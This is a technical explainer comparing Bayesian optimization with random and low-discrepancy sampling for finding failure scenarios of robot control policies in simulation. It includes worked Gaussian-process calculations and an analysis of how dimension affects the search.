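# Bayesian optimization versus random sampling in the search for robot policy failures

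## The search for failures in simulation

Developers test robot controllers in simulators because simulated crashes damage no hardware and a simulator can run many more tests than a physical robot can. Falsification is testing that deliberately searches for failures. A program picks a test situation, runs it, checks whether the robot broke a stated requirement, and tries another situation if it did not. The program can pick situations at random or use earlier results to predict where a failure might lie, and Bayesian optimization is a widely studied way to make that prediction. There is no general answer to whether such predictions find more failures than random sampling does in the same number of simulations. Published results conflict, in good part because experiments differ in how many things they vary and how rare the failures are.

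### One test and its vocabulary

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for failures on robot-arm tasks such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. The controller under test, called the *policy*, maps the robot's observations to its actions. Here the policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The three VLAs in the study succeed on 96 to 98 percent of trials in the default scene layout, so a search for failures has to rearrange the scene.

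*Scenario parameters* are the numbers that define one simulated test, and the *dimension* d is how many there are. Zhao and colleagues use 25: the positions of the objects on the table, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the table background and of reflected light. A *scenario* is one setting of all 25, and a *rollout* is one simulated attempt at the task. Some scenarios make no sense as tests, such as when the bowl is so far from the plate that the instruction no longer describes the scene. Zhao and colleagues shift these scenarios to the nearest valid layout before running them.

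A policy fails when it violates a requirement. Suppose the gripper must close within 3 cm of the bowl's rim. The *safety margin* is then 3 cm minus the actual distance, so it is 2 cm if the gripper closes 1 cm away and −2 cm if it closes 5 cm away. In general, the margin is a number computed from the simulation that is negative if the policy violated the requirement and otherwise shows how close the policy came to violating it. Much of the literature calls this number "robustness", including *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021).

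Requirements with several clauses also reduce to one number. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30 percent. The quadcopter complies if its battery is at least 30 percent or its altitude is below 3 m, and because the clauses are joined by "or", the overall margin is the larger of their two margins. If a requirement joins two clauses with "and", the overall margin is the smaller of the two.

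Guided search depends on distinguishing near misses from comfortable successes, but not every study measures how close a policy came to failing. Zhao and colleagues record only success or failure, run each scenario four times, and score it by the share of failed rollouts. That share can take only five values, so many scenarios tie, and they note that ties give an optimizer little information.

The program that picks the scenarios is the *falsifier*, and the number of simulations it may spend is its *budget* (3,200 rollouts per method in the bowl study). It works in a loop:

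1. Choose a scenario.
2. Simulate the policy in it.
3. Compute the safety margin.
4. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise store whatever the method stores and go back to the first step.

Some experiments continue after the first failure and count how many they find. Either way, the falsifier treats the simulator and policy as a black box, setting only the parameters and observing only the margin. Finding failures is also a narrower task than estimating how often the policy would fail in use, which Corso and colleagues treat separately.

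### Four ways to choose the next scenario

**Uniform random sampling** draws every parameter independently from its allowed range. It doesn't use results from past simulations, so each draw has the same chance of exposing a failure. That chance is the *failure volume* p, the share of the scenario space in which the policy fails, and it alone determines how long random sampling takes to find a failure.

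**Low-discrepancy sampling** also ignores the margins but spreads its scenarios more evenly than random sampling does. Corso and colleagues measure unevenness by the star discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all regions of the scenario space, between the fraction of scenarios inside a region and that region's share of the total volume. Halton and Sobol sequences are deterministic and keep this discrepancy small. A Halton sequence for two parameters starts at (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9) and keeps filling the widest empty spaces. The method only has to store its place in the sequence.

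**Evolutionary search** keeps a population or distribution of scenarios and shifts it towards those with the lowest margins. Genetic algorithms do this by combining pairs of low-margin scenarios and making random changes to the results. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, adapts a Gaussian distribution instead. In the notation of Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, slightly changed, each new scenario is

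x = m + s · N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the distribution, s the step size, and N(0, C) a random normal vector whose covariance matrix C gives the cloud of scenarios its shape. Each generation runs as follows. The falsifier draws a batch of scenarios, simulates them all and ranks them by margin. It moves m to a weighted average of the lowest-margin scenarios, with the most weight on the lowest. It stretches C along the directions in which those scenarios lay, and it lengthens s if the centre keeps moving the same way, or shortens s if successive moves cancel out. Zhao and colleagues draw eight scenarios per generation and run each four times, so their budget pays for 100 generations.

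CMA-ES discards the individual scenarios and margins but keeps a running summary of them in m, s and C. Ghosh and colleagues write that methods of this sort use none of the information from earlier simulations, which seems too strong.

**Bayesian optimization** (BO) stores every past scenario with its margin and fits a *surrogate* to this data. The surrogate is a fast model that predicts the margins of scenarios not yet simulated. It is usually a *Gaussian process* (GP), which gives a predicted mean and an uncertainty for each untried scenario. An *acquisition function* uses both to choose the next scenario. The falsifier simulates it, refits the surrogate and repeats.

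The surrogate needs some data to start from. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that samples its first batch of scenarios uniformly at random and stops if one of them fails. On an easy problem, a BO run of this kind may therefore use only random sampling.

### One step of Bayesian optimization in numbers

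Suppose only one parameter varies, the bowl's position x along a 40 cm strip of table. In three simulations, with the bowl at 0, 20 and 40 cm, the margins were 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 cm, and the policy has not failed yet. The next step is to choose the bowl's position for the fourth simulation.

A GP treats the margins at any set of positions as jointly normal random variables. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the margins at two positions. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the common Gaussian kernel, which for this example can be

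k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 200)

with x in centimetres. Positions 10 cm apart then have a correlation of 0.61, and positions 20 cm apart 0.14. Let the prior mean μ₀, the predicted margin before any data, be 1 cm. After the three simulations, the predicted mean and variance at a new position x are

μ(x) = μ₀ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ₀)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the observed margins, K is the 3 × 3 table of kernel values between the simulated positions, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of those positions. If repeated rollouts of one scenario give different margins, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

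The observed margins differ from the prior mean by 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by K⁻¹ gives the weights 1.10, −0.73 and 0.60. Now try x = 27.5 cm, where k(x) is (0.02, 0.75, 0.46). The mean is

1 + 1.10 × 0.02 − 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.75

and the variance is 1 − 0.704 = 0.296, so σ is 0.544.

The acquisition function in this example is the *lower confidence bound*, μ(x) − βσ(x), where β sets how much uncertainty counts. The falsifier simulates the position where this bound is lowest. Srinivas and colleagues analysed the equivalent rule for maximization, which uses an upper bound, and explained why it needs both terms. Choosing by the mean alone tends to get stuck at a shallow local optimum, while choosing by uncertainty alone uses simulations on regions only because they are unfamiliar.

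| Bowl position | Mean μ | Uncertainty σ | Bound, β = 2 | Bound, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 20 cm (simulated) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 cm | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| 27.5 cm | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.34 | 0.48 |
| 30 cm | 0.93 | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.64 |

With β = 2, the bound is lowest near 27.5 cm, so the fourth simulation puts the bowl there. That spot is near the worst result so far, on the side where the other neighbour also did worse, and far enough away that the result is uncertain. With β = 0.5, the bowl would go at about 24 cm, much closer to the known low point. Ramezani and colleagues set β by a formula that grows slowly with the number of simulations and gives roughly 0.5 at this stage. They call the best value of β an open question.

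The bound can be negative even where failure is unlikely. At 27.5 cm, the GP gives a negative margin a probability of about 8 percent. If the simulation returns a negative margin, the search ends. If it returns 0.9, for example, the uncertainty at that position drops to zero, and after the GP is refitted, the fifth simulation will probably be at a different position.

The example takes the kernel's settings as given, but in practice the falsifier has to estimate them from the same few simulations, often by picking the values that make the observed margins most probable. Several acquisition functions are also available. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, with a worse result counting as zero. It is the most common one according to *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes a software package for BO. *Probability of improvement* is the chance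 that a new result falls below a target, and Ramezani and colleagues point out that for falsification the target should be negative. *Thompson sampling* draws one random function from the GP and simulates the scenario where that function is lowest.

A random forest can replace the GP. It fits many decision trees to the past simulations and uses the average of their predictions as μ and the spread as σ. A neural network predicts the margin in a single pass. Falsifiers either train several networks to get a spread or skip the uncertainty estimate and simulate the scenarios with the lowest predicted margins.

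### What a simulation costs

Bayesian optimization aims to reduce the number of simulations needed, so its value depends on how long each simulation takes. For robot arms, that time has become short. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboScope Kit*, timed the standard evaluation code for one VLA. On a single GPU, 500 episodes of LIBERO-Long, a set of longer manipulation tasks, took about 50 minutes, or 6 seconds each. On four GPUs, 5,000 episodes of the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin Easy took 17.5 hours. Much of that time was wasted. The GPU was busy only 14.3 percent of the time on LIBERO-Long, and on RoboTwin the policy used only one in every 16 camera images that the simulator rendered. By running many simulators at once and skipping the unused images, Wu and colleagues cut the 17.5 hours to 66 minutes, or under a second per episode. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning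 for VLAs, reports a similar average of 0.81 seconds per rollout.

Household simulations are much slower. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a household-robot competition, reports that one simulator runs at about 5.5 steps per second, while real time requires 30. At that rate, ten minutes of simulated housework take about 55 minutes to compute. Six simulators sharing a GPU have a combined speed slightly above real time, but no episode finishes sooner.

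Running simulations in parallel favours random sampling. A random falsifier can choose all its scenarios before the first simulation starts and run as many at once as the hardware allows. CMA-ES can do the same within a generation, but it has to wait for the slowest rollout before starting the next. Plain Bayesian optimization (BO) cannot choose a scenario until the previous one has returned its margin. At 6 seconds each, 3,200 rollouts in sequence take more than five hours. Some versions of BO choose scenarios in batches, but the choices within a batch cannot use one another's results.

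Random sampling also needs only a range for each parameter, whereas BO requires choosing a kernel, an acquisition function, settings such as β and the number of initial samples. The computing time for a GP grows with the cube of the number of simulations. Frazier describes BO as a method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, with budgets of a few hundred evaluations and usually no more than 20 parameters. The bowl test has 25 parameters and uses thousands of rollouts that take seconds each, so it falls outside all these limits.

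## How many simulations random and low-discrepancy sampling need

Uniform random sampling is the usual baseline that a guided falsifier has to beat. Its performance can be calculated from the failure volume p, without an experiment. Low-discrepancy sampling is harder to analyse, but there are firm limits on how much it can improve on random sampling.

### The wait for a first failure

Each random scenario misses the failure region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure in n simulations is

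1 − (1 − p)^n

In random sampling, where each simulation has probability p of producing a failure, the number of simulations up to the first failure follows a geometric distribution. *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* (Chen, Kuo and Merkel, 2004) shows this for random software tests. The mean is 1/p, but the number varies widely between searches. At p = 0.01, the mean is 100 simulations, but half of searches find a failure within 69, and 37 percent have found none after 100.

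To be 95 percent sure of a failure, set (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The exact number of simulations is 299 for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. The larger number is most of the 3,200 rollouts that Zhao and colleagues allowed each method in their bowl study.

By the same formula, if 299 random simulations produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.01. A guided search that finds no failure doesn't support such a simple statement, because its scenarios are not a random sample of the space.

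Many policies are partly random, so a policy can fail in a scenario once and succeed in it the next time. The formulas still hold if p is the average chance of failure over all scenarios and each draw gets one rollout. This randomness can make a single failed rollout very easy to find. In the bowl study, repeating the default trial without any search would produce a failure after 25 to 50 attempts on average.

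### Where the dimension comes in

These formulas do not depend on the dimension d. With p = 0.01, random sampling needs 100 simulations on average to find a failure, whether a scenario has 2 parameters or 200. Adding parameters changes this average only if it changes p.

Suppose the policy fails only when the bowl and the lamp are each in one particular fifth of their ranges. The failure region is then a box with volume p = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding 38 parameters that don't affect the policy, such as the colours of distant objects, leaves p unchanged because the box spans the whole range of each one. At d = 40, random sampling therefore still needs 25 simulations on average to find a failure.

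The number of simulations needed is very different if the extra parameters affect whether the policy fails. The table covers failures that occur only when several parameters are each in a particular fifth of their range.

| Parameters that matter | Failure volume p | Mean wait | Simulations for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 125 | 373 |
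| 5 | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 9,361 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 9.8 million | 29 million |

At 6 seconds per simulation, run one after another, the mean wait in the last row is about 22 months.

Real parameters are seldom either decisive or irrelevant. If, in the two-parameter box example, each of 23 other parameters also prevents the failure in one tenth of its range, each alone multiplies p by only 0.9. Together they multiply it by 0.9^23, or 0.089, and the mean number of simulations needed to find a failure rises from 25 to 282. Many weak influences can therefore slow random sampling about as much as one or two strong ones.

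New parameters can also make failures easier to find. If the camera's position and angle create a separate failure region that also covers 4 percent of the space, independently of the first, p rises to 1 − 0.96², or 0.078, and the mean wait drops to 13 simulations. So random sampling needs no more simulations when the added parameters don't affect the policy, and fewer when they add new ways to fail. It needs more when a failure requires many parameters to take particular values together. Widening the ranges can also increase the number needed. For example, doubling the ranges of the bowl and lamp positions without adding any failures cuts p from 0.04 to 0.01.

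### The effective-dimension argument

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) makes the best-known case for random search in many dimensions. Bergstra and Bengio were looking for good neural network settings, such as the learning rate, whereas a falsifier looks for bad scenarios, but the search problem is otherwise the same. They argued that random search works because the functions people tune have a low *effective dimension*. A function of two variables, for example, has a low effective dimension if a function of only one of them approximates it well. For a falsifier, the effective dimension is the number of scenario parameters that materially affect the safety margin.

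They criticized grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per parameter. Nine trials on a 3 × 3 grid test only three values of each parameter, so if only one parameter matters, six of the trials are repeats. Nine random trials test nine different values of whichever parameter matters. The number of wasted trials on a grid grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant parameters, while random search does as well as it would if it searched only the relevant ones.

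Bergstra and Bengio then checked whether real tuning problems look like this. They trained networks with randomly drawn settings on eight image data sets and fitted a Gaussian process to the results, with a separate length scale for each of seven settings. A short length scale means that small changes in a setting change the result. Between one and four settings mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied, so no single grid designed in advance would have suited every data set. Two random trials often gave a reasonable result when the effective dimension was 1 or 2, but random search consistently needed at least eight when it was 3 or 4.

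Their hardest test had up to 32 settings, and random search did less well there. They compared 128 random trials with an expert's mix of manual and grid search, which used 41 trials on average. Random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The expert adapted to earlier results, including results from other data sets, so this is some evidence that adaptive search helps when the good region is small, though it isn't a clean comparison of algorithms.

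Driving tests can have a low effective dimension too. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) tested a neural network that follows another car, varying five parameters: the initial gap, the lead car's top speed, its colour, the number of lanes and the density of fog. Fog had the largest effect. In the foggier half of the range, 15 of 49 tests failed because the car hardly moved, against 1 of 51 in the clearer half. There were 12 collisions in the clearer half and none in the foggier half. The number of lanes made no difference to collisions, with seven on two lanes and seven on four.

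This argument is not specific to random search. A surrogate could also learn which parameters matter, and some versions of Bayesian optimization search a low-dimensional embedding of the space for this reason. But a surrogate needs simulations to find the relevant parameters, whereas random sampling works without identifying them.

### How low-discrepancy points are built

A Halton sequence assigns each parameter its own base, usually successive primes (2, 3, 5 and so on). The k-th value of a parameter is "0." followed by the digits of k in that parameter's base, in reverse order. With two parameters, the sixth scenario is (3/8, 2/9). In base 2, 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3, it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9.

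Reversing the digits makes the fastest-changing digit of k control the largest jumps in position. The remainder of k after division by 4 determines which quarter of its range the first parameter is in, and the remainder after division by 3 determines which third the second parameter is in. Since 4 and 3 have no common factor, any 12 consecutive points cover all 12 combinations exactly once. If a failure region fills one of these 12 cells, 12 consecutive simulations will hit it, while 12 random draws would miss it 35 percent of the time.

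Sobol sequences use base 2 for every parameter and combine the binary digits of k differently for each. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) notes that if every range is cut in half, the first 2^d points put exactly one in each of the resulting boxes. Latin hypercube sampling is simpler. It divides each parameter's range into n equal intervals and places n scenarios so that each interval contains exactly one, pairing the intervals of different parameters at random. This covers each parameter evenly, but not necessarily their combinations, since all n points could by chance lie along a diagonal.

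Dispersion, another common measure of how evenly samples are spread, is the size of the largest empty hole between them, measured by radius or volume. It matters more than discrepancy for finding failures, because a failure region larger than the largest hole must contain a sample. *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) argues that dispersion also matters more for optimization in general, because it directly limits how far the best sampled point can be from the true optimum, and discrepancy doesn't. Low discrepancy implies low dispersion, but the converse is false.

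The standard guarantee for these sequences is that the discrepancy of n points shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

(log n)^d / n

For random points, discrepancy shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The bound for low-discrepancy points, (log n)^d/n up to a constant, eventually becomes much smaller, but this can take a very large n. With n = 1,000 and the constant ignored, the bound is 0.05 for two parameters and 15.7 for five. Discrepancy can't exceed 1, so the second figure is uninformative. For a fixed d, the bound grows with n until n reaches e^d, which is about 22,000 for ten parameters and 72 billion for the 25 in the bowl study. The points may still be well spread, but the theorem can't guarantee it for any number of simulations a tester could realistically run.

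A Halton sequence for ten parameters uses the first ten primes, 2 through 29, as bases, one per parameter. Dividing each parameter's range into as many equal parts as its base gives 6.5 billion cells, so the sequence needs 6.5 billion simulations to visit every cell once.

### Why a few relevant parameters stay evenly covered

Random and Halton sampling need fewer simulations when only a few of the parameters matter. Dropping coordinates from a Halton sequence leaves a Halton sequence in the remaining bases. If the two relevant parameters have bases 2 and 3, the guarantee about 12 consecutive points holds whether the scenario has 2 parameters or 40. Bousquet and colleagues prove more generally that when only m parameters matter, the typical distance from the target to the nearest of n points, measured in those parameters, shrinks like n^(−1/m) for both random and Halton points. For a grid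 it shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the total number of parameters, including the irrelevant ones.

How well a Halton sequence covers the space depends on which parameters matter. The 25th prime is 97, so the 25th parameter takes the values 1/97, 2/97, 3/97 and so on, and after 48 scenarios it is still in the lower half of its range. The 24th parameter, with base 89, rises at almost the same rate, so the first 88 points lie close to a diagonal line in those two parameters. If these two are the ones that matter, visiting every cell of an 89 × 97 grid takes 8,633 points. This helps to explain why *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) warns that low-discrepancy sequences may cover low-dimensional projections unevenly, although in theory projections behave well. The theory applies to large n, which testers often don't reach.

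One remedy is to assign the small bases to the parameters most likely to matter, if the tester has a good guess. Without one, the tester can use *scrambling*, which permutes the digits before reversing them and so breaks up the slow climbs. Bousquet and colleagues tested both remedies on simple functions with 2 to 16 variables and 37 trials per search. When the important variables came last, plain Halton sequences and the closely related Hammersley sequences, which space one coordinate evenly, did worse than random search in 8 and 16 dimensions, but scrambled versions still did better than random search. If a driving or manipulation study reports poor results for an unscrambled Halton sampler in many dimensions, the slow climbs may therefore be the cause.

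### How much even coverage can gain

Even perfect spacing has a limited effect. If nothing is known about where the failure region lies, each of n points has a chance p of landing in it, however the points are arranged. At best these chances add up, so a sampler that ignores the margins finds a failure with probability at most np. Random sampling already achieves 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01, the two probabilities compare as follows:

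| Simulations | Random sampling | Best possible without using margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 300 | 95% | 100% |

The ratio between the columns never exceeds about 1.6, and it is largest when n is near 1/p. When n is much smaller than 1/p, two random points rarely fall in the same failure region, so spacing the points more evenly helps very little. This is usually the case when many parameters matter, which is why low-discrepancy sampling then performs like random sampling.

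A similar limit applies to the mean number of tests needed to find the first failure. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, consider a software tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of a failure region but not its location. The best strategy is to lay out a grid of tests with gaps just small enough that one test must land in the region, and run them in any order. The grid has about 1/p tests, and on average the tester finds the first failure halfway through, so the mean is about 1/(2p), half that of random testing. No strategy can do better without information about the region's location. The original proof is in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008).

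*Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* (Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues, 2019) reports a compatible result for the distance to an unknown optimum. Latin hypercube sampling and several other evenly spread designs improve on random search only by a constant factor, including when some variables are irrelevant. With n simulations and d relevant parameters, the distance shrinks like n^(−1/d) however the points are arranged, so halving it when d is 25 takes 33 million times as many simulations.

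Measured gains fit within these limits. Bergstra and Bengio hid a target, either a cube or a box with random proportions, that covered 1 percent of a space with three or five dimensions. They counted how often each method found it with up to 512 trials. Sobol points were consistently the best by a few percentage points, mostly between 100 and 300 trials, where the table above allows the largest gains. Latin hypercube sampling was no better than random. A few grids beat Sobol points on the cubes, but most grids did worst, and none was competitive on the boxes with random proportions.

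Bousquet and colleagues report larger gains in tuning real neural networks with a scrambled and randomly shifted Hammersley sequence. In one task with three settings and very wide ranges, they estimate that random search would have needed 350 percent more trials to match the sequence at budgets of 5 to 12 trials, and 13 percent more at budgets of 25 to 145. The first figure probably won't carry over to a 25-parameter scene, because this task favored an even sampler. It had few enough parameters to cover evenly, and one of them was the learning rate, which often has the largest effect.

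Majumdar and colleagues compared random and Halton sampling on a car driven by a learned policy as it approaches a pedestrian who steps into the road. They varied the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance when the crossing starts, and ran 100 tests with each method. Random sampling produced 7 collisions and Halton sampling 10, a difference well within chance for 100 tests. In theory, both methods should find np failures on average, and Halton sampling's even spacing only makes the count more predictable. The methods differed more clearly in the gaps they left. The largest empty rectangle covered 9.2 percent of the space with random points and 4.1 percent with Halton points. The Halton points were therefore certain to hit any rectangular failure region covering 5 percent of the space, but 100 random draws would also hit a given region of that size 99.4 percent of the time.

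Software testing has a much larger literature on this question. *Adaptive random testing* draws several random candidates at each step and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. It uses the locations of earlier tests but ignores how close they came to failing. Chen and colleagues report that, on 12 numerical programs with planted errors, this method usually cut the mean number of tests needed to find the first failure by 30 to 50 percent compared with random testing, close to the theoretical maximum. They also report gains in a similar range from testing with low-discrepancy sequences.

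Those results come mostly from input spaces with few dimensions. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, reviewed 140 papers and found that 96 percent of those simulating numerical inputs used two dimensions, while no number of dimensions above four appeared in more than 5 percent. Adaptive random testing works best with few dimensions, a low failure rate and a small number of compact failure regions, and it can do worse than random testing when these conditions don't hold. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, object that the supporting evidence comes from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. High failure rates may be realistic for robot policies, but their scenario spaces rarely have only two dimensions.

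Choosing evenly spaced points takes almost no computation compared with running a robot simulation, so a scrambled low-discrepancy sequence is a sensible default even if the gain is small. It also suits the first batch of a surrogate-based search. Bousquet and colleagues started Bayesian optimization this way and found that it usually beat a random start on test functions in 12 dimensions, but results in 2 dimensions were mixed.

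### When there is nothing left to save

The 50 percent limit does not apply to a falsifier that uses safety margins, because near misses help it locate failures. Random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find a failure, and any falsifier needs at least one, so the average saving is at most 1/p − 1 simulations. At p = 0.2, random sampling needs five simulations on average, and a perfect falsifier would save four of them. At p = 0.001, it would save 999.

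Bayesian optimization can't come near this limit when p is large, because its first batch of random scenarios often ends the search. A first batch of ten ends 89 percent of searches at p = 0.2, 34 percent at p = 0.04 and 1 percent at p = 0.001.

Bergstra and Bengio saw the same thing on their easiest data set, where experiments of four or eight random trials often did as well as much larger ones. They concluded that the good region filled between an eighth and a quarter of the space, and found it hard to imagine any optimizer doing much better on a seven-dimensional problem.

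Guidance helps more when a tester wants many failures than when one is enough. In the pedestrian test, Majumdar and colleagues also tried using 85 simulations for sampling and the last 15 for a local search around the five scenarios with the fastest collisions. The number of collisions rose from 7 to 13 with random starting points and from 10 to 20 with Halton points. But many of the extra collisions were small variations on ones already found, and the first collision came no sooner.

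Corso and colleagues describe random search as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. The table of waits shows why. If a failure requires five parameters to fall within particular ranges at once, thousands of simulations may run without a failure. Guided search can then save many simulations, provided that the margins of the scenarios that passed indicate where the failures are.

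## What added dimensions do to surrogate models

Adding scenario parameters slows random sampling only if it shrinks the failure volume. A Gaussian process (GP) can predict less accurately even when the failure volume stays the same, because it predicts a scenario's margin from nearby scenarios, and extra parameters move scenarios apart. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan et al., 2025) notes that naive Bayesian optimization (BO) can do worse than random search above 10 dimensions. Since 2024, however, several studies have found that small changes to the GP remove much of this disadvantage, at least on the usual benchmarks.

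### Distances between scenarios

If each of the d scenario parameters is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and two scenarios are drawn uniformly at random, the squared difference in each parameter averages 1/6. Squared differences add up over the parameters, so the typical distance between the scenarios is √(d/6).

The kernel converts this distance into a correlation. In the bowl example, the correlation between two positions a distance r apart was exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ was 10 cm, a quarter of the strip. The table uses a longer length scale, half of each parameter's range. The table's last column gives the share of the cube in which at least one parameter is close to one of its limits, meaning within 5 percent of its range.

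| Dimension d | Typical distance | Correlation at that distance | Share of the cube near an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 65% |
| 20 | 1.83 | 0.001 | 88% |
| 25 | 2.04 | 0.0002 | 93% |

With the bowl study's 25 parameters, observing the margin of one scenario barely changes the GP's prediction for another. At this length scale, even 1,000 random simulations reduce the GP's variance at an average untried scenario by only about 1 percent, and the predicted margin stays close to the prior mean almost everywhere.

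Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) found the same thing in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* by comparing a GP with a model in which all points are independent. They used the same length scale and spread the points evenly. In 18 dimensions, the two models became distinguishable only after about 3,000 points, and in 24 dimensions, 5,000 points were not enough.

The typical correlation between points shrinks as parameters are added if the length scale stays fixed. A longer length scale is justified if the margin changes gently with each parameter, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 raises the typical correlation at d = 25 from 0.0002 to 0.12.

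### Edges and the best scenario so far

A scenario at an edge of the cube has simulated neighbours only on its inner side, so the GP's uncertainty tends to be highest at the edges and corners. When d is large, most of the cube's volume is near an edge. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty is therefore usually said to keep choosing extreme scenarios to simulate.

With 25 parameters, 93 percent of randomly sampled scenarios have at least one parameter near a limit, but the average scenario has only two or three. A search that samples where the surrogate model is most uncertain can push many parameters to their limits at once.

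Hvarfner and colleagues dispute the usual account for expected improvement. Suppose the GP treats all past scenarios as independent, and the best margin so far is a standard deviations below the prior mean. They prove that the next scenario's correlation ρ with the best one must then satisfy

ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ a

After 30 random simulations, the best margin is typically about two standard deviations below the mean, so ρ must be at least 0.75. At a length scale of 0.5, this puts the next scenario within 0.38 of the best one, whereas two random scenarios at d = 25 are typically 2.04 apart. The search therefore stays near the best scenario rather than moving to the edges, and leaves most of the cube unexplored.

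The lower confidence bound behaves similarly under the same assumptions. It is lowest at ρ = a/√(a² + β²), which is 0.71 when a and β are both 2. A larger β moves the next scenario farther away.

BO can still choose scenarios at the edges of the search space. If the fit gives a parameter a very long length scale, the GP's predictions barely change with that parameter, and the next scenario may set it to its limit. Doumont and colleagues prove that BO with a surrogate linear in the parameters always chooses a scenario on the boundary. On two benchmarks with 124 and 388 parameters, BO with their plain linear surrogate set every parameter to a limit, while BO with a GP using the common Gaussian kernel did so for at most half of the parameters.

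Ramezani and colleagues point out that in many falsification problems, corner points, where the inputs are at the limits of their ranges, violate the requirement being tested. A search drawn to the edges therefore wastes simulations mainly when failures need intermediate values, such as a bowl partly hidden behind another object.

### What the theory guarantees

Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound on how badly a GP search can do. For a falsifier, the *regret* of one simulation is the difference between its margin and the lowest margin anywhere in the space. Let R_T be the total regret over T simulations. If the margin really is a draw from the GP, then with high probability

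R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T) + 2

Here C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²), σ² is the noise variance, and β_T is the square of the weight on uncertainty in the acquisition function. The term γ_T is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T simulations could reveal about the margin:

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K)

The maximum is over all sets of T scenarios, and K is the table of kernel values between them. If γ_T grows slowly, a few simulations provide most of the available information, and the average regret per simulation must shrink.

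If all scenarios are independent, K is the identity matrix and γ_T = (T/2) log(1 + σ⁻²). Substituting this into the bound gives R_T ≤ 2T√β_T + 2, which doesn't guarantee that the average regret will fall, however many simulations the falsifier runs.

For the Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, the maximum information gain from T simulations, γ_T, grows at most like (log T)^(d+1). Ignoring the constant, this is 330 for 1,000 simulations in two dimensions and about 7 × 10²¹ in 25 dimensions, where it drops below T only when T exceeds 10⁵⁴. The Matérn kernel, which suits rougher functions, has a bound that grows like a power of T. For the common 5/2 version, that power is 0.55 at d = 2 and 0.99 at d = 25, close to the power of 1 for independent scenarios. For a linear function, the bound is only d log T, or 173 for 1,000 simulations at d = 25.

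The weight on uncertainty must also grow with the number of parameters, d, for the theorem to hold. With the theorem's smoothness constants set to 1 and a 90 percent guarantee, the weight at the 100th simulation is about 8 for two parameters and about 26 for 25 parameters. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their experiments after dividing β_T, the square of this weight, by five.

These are upper limits on regret, so a useless bound doesn't prove that the search will do badly. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is known, while a real falsifier has to estimate it.

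### Fitting the model and choosing a scenario

A GP usually has a separate length scale for each parameter, so it can learn which parameters matter. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) shows why a small first batch can't determine all the length scales. They affect the fit only through the weighted distances between pairs of simulated scenarios, and ten scenarios form only 45 pairs. With more than 45 parameters, some changes to the length scales leave the fit unchanged but alter the predictions for new scenarios.

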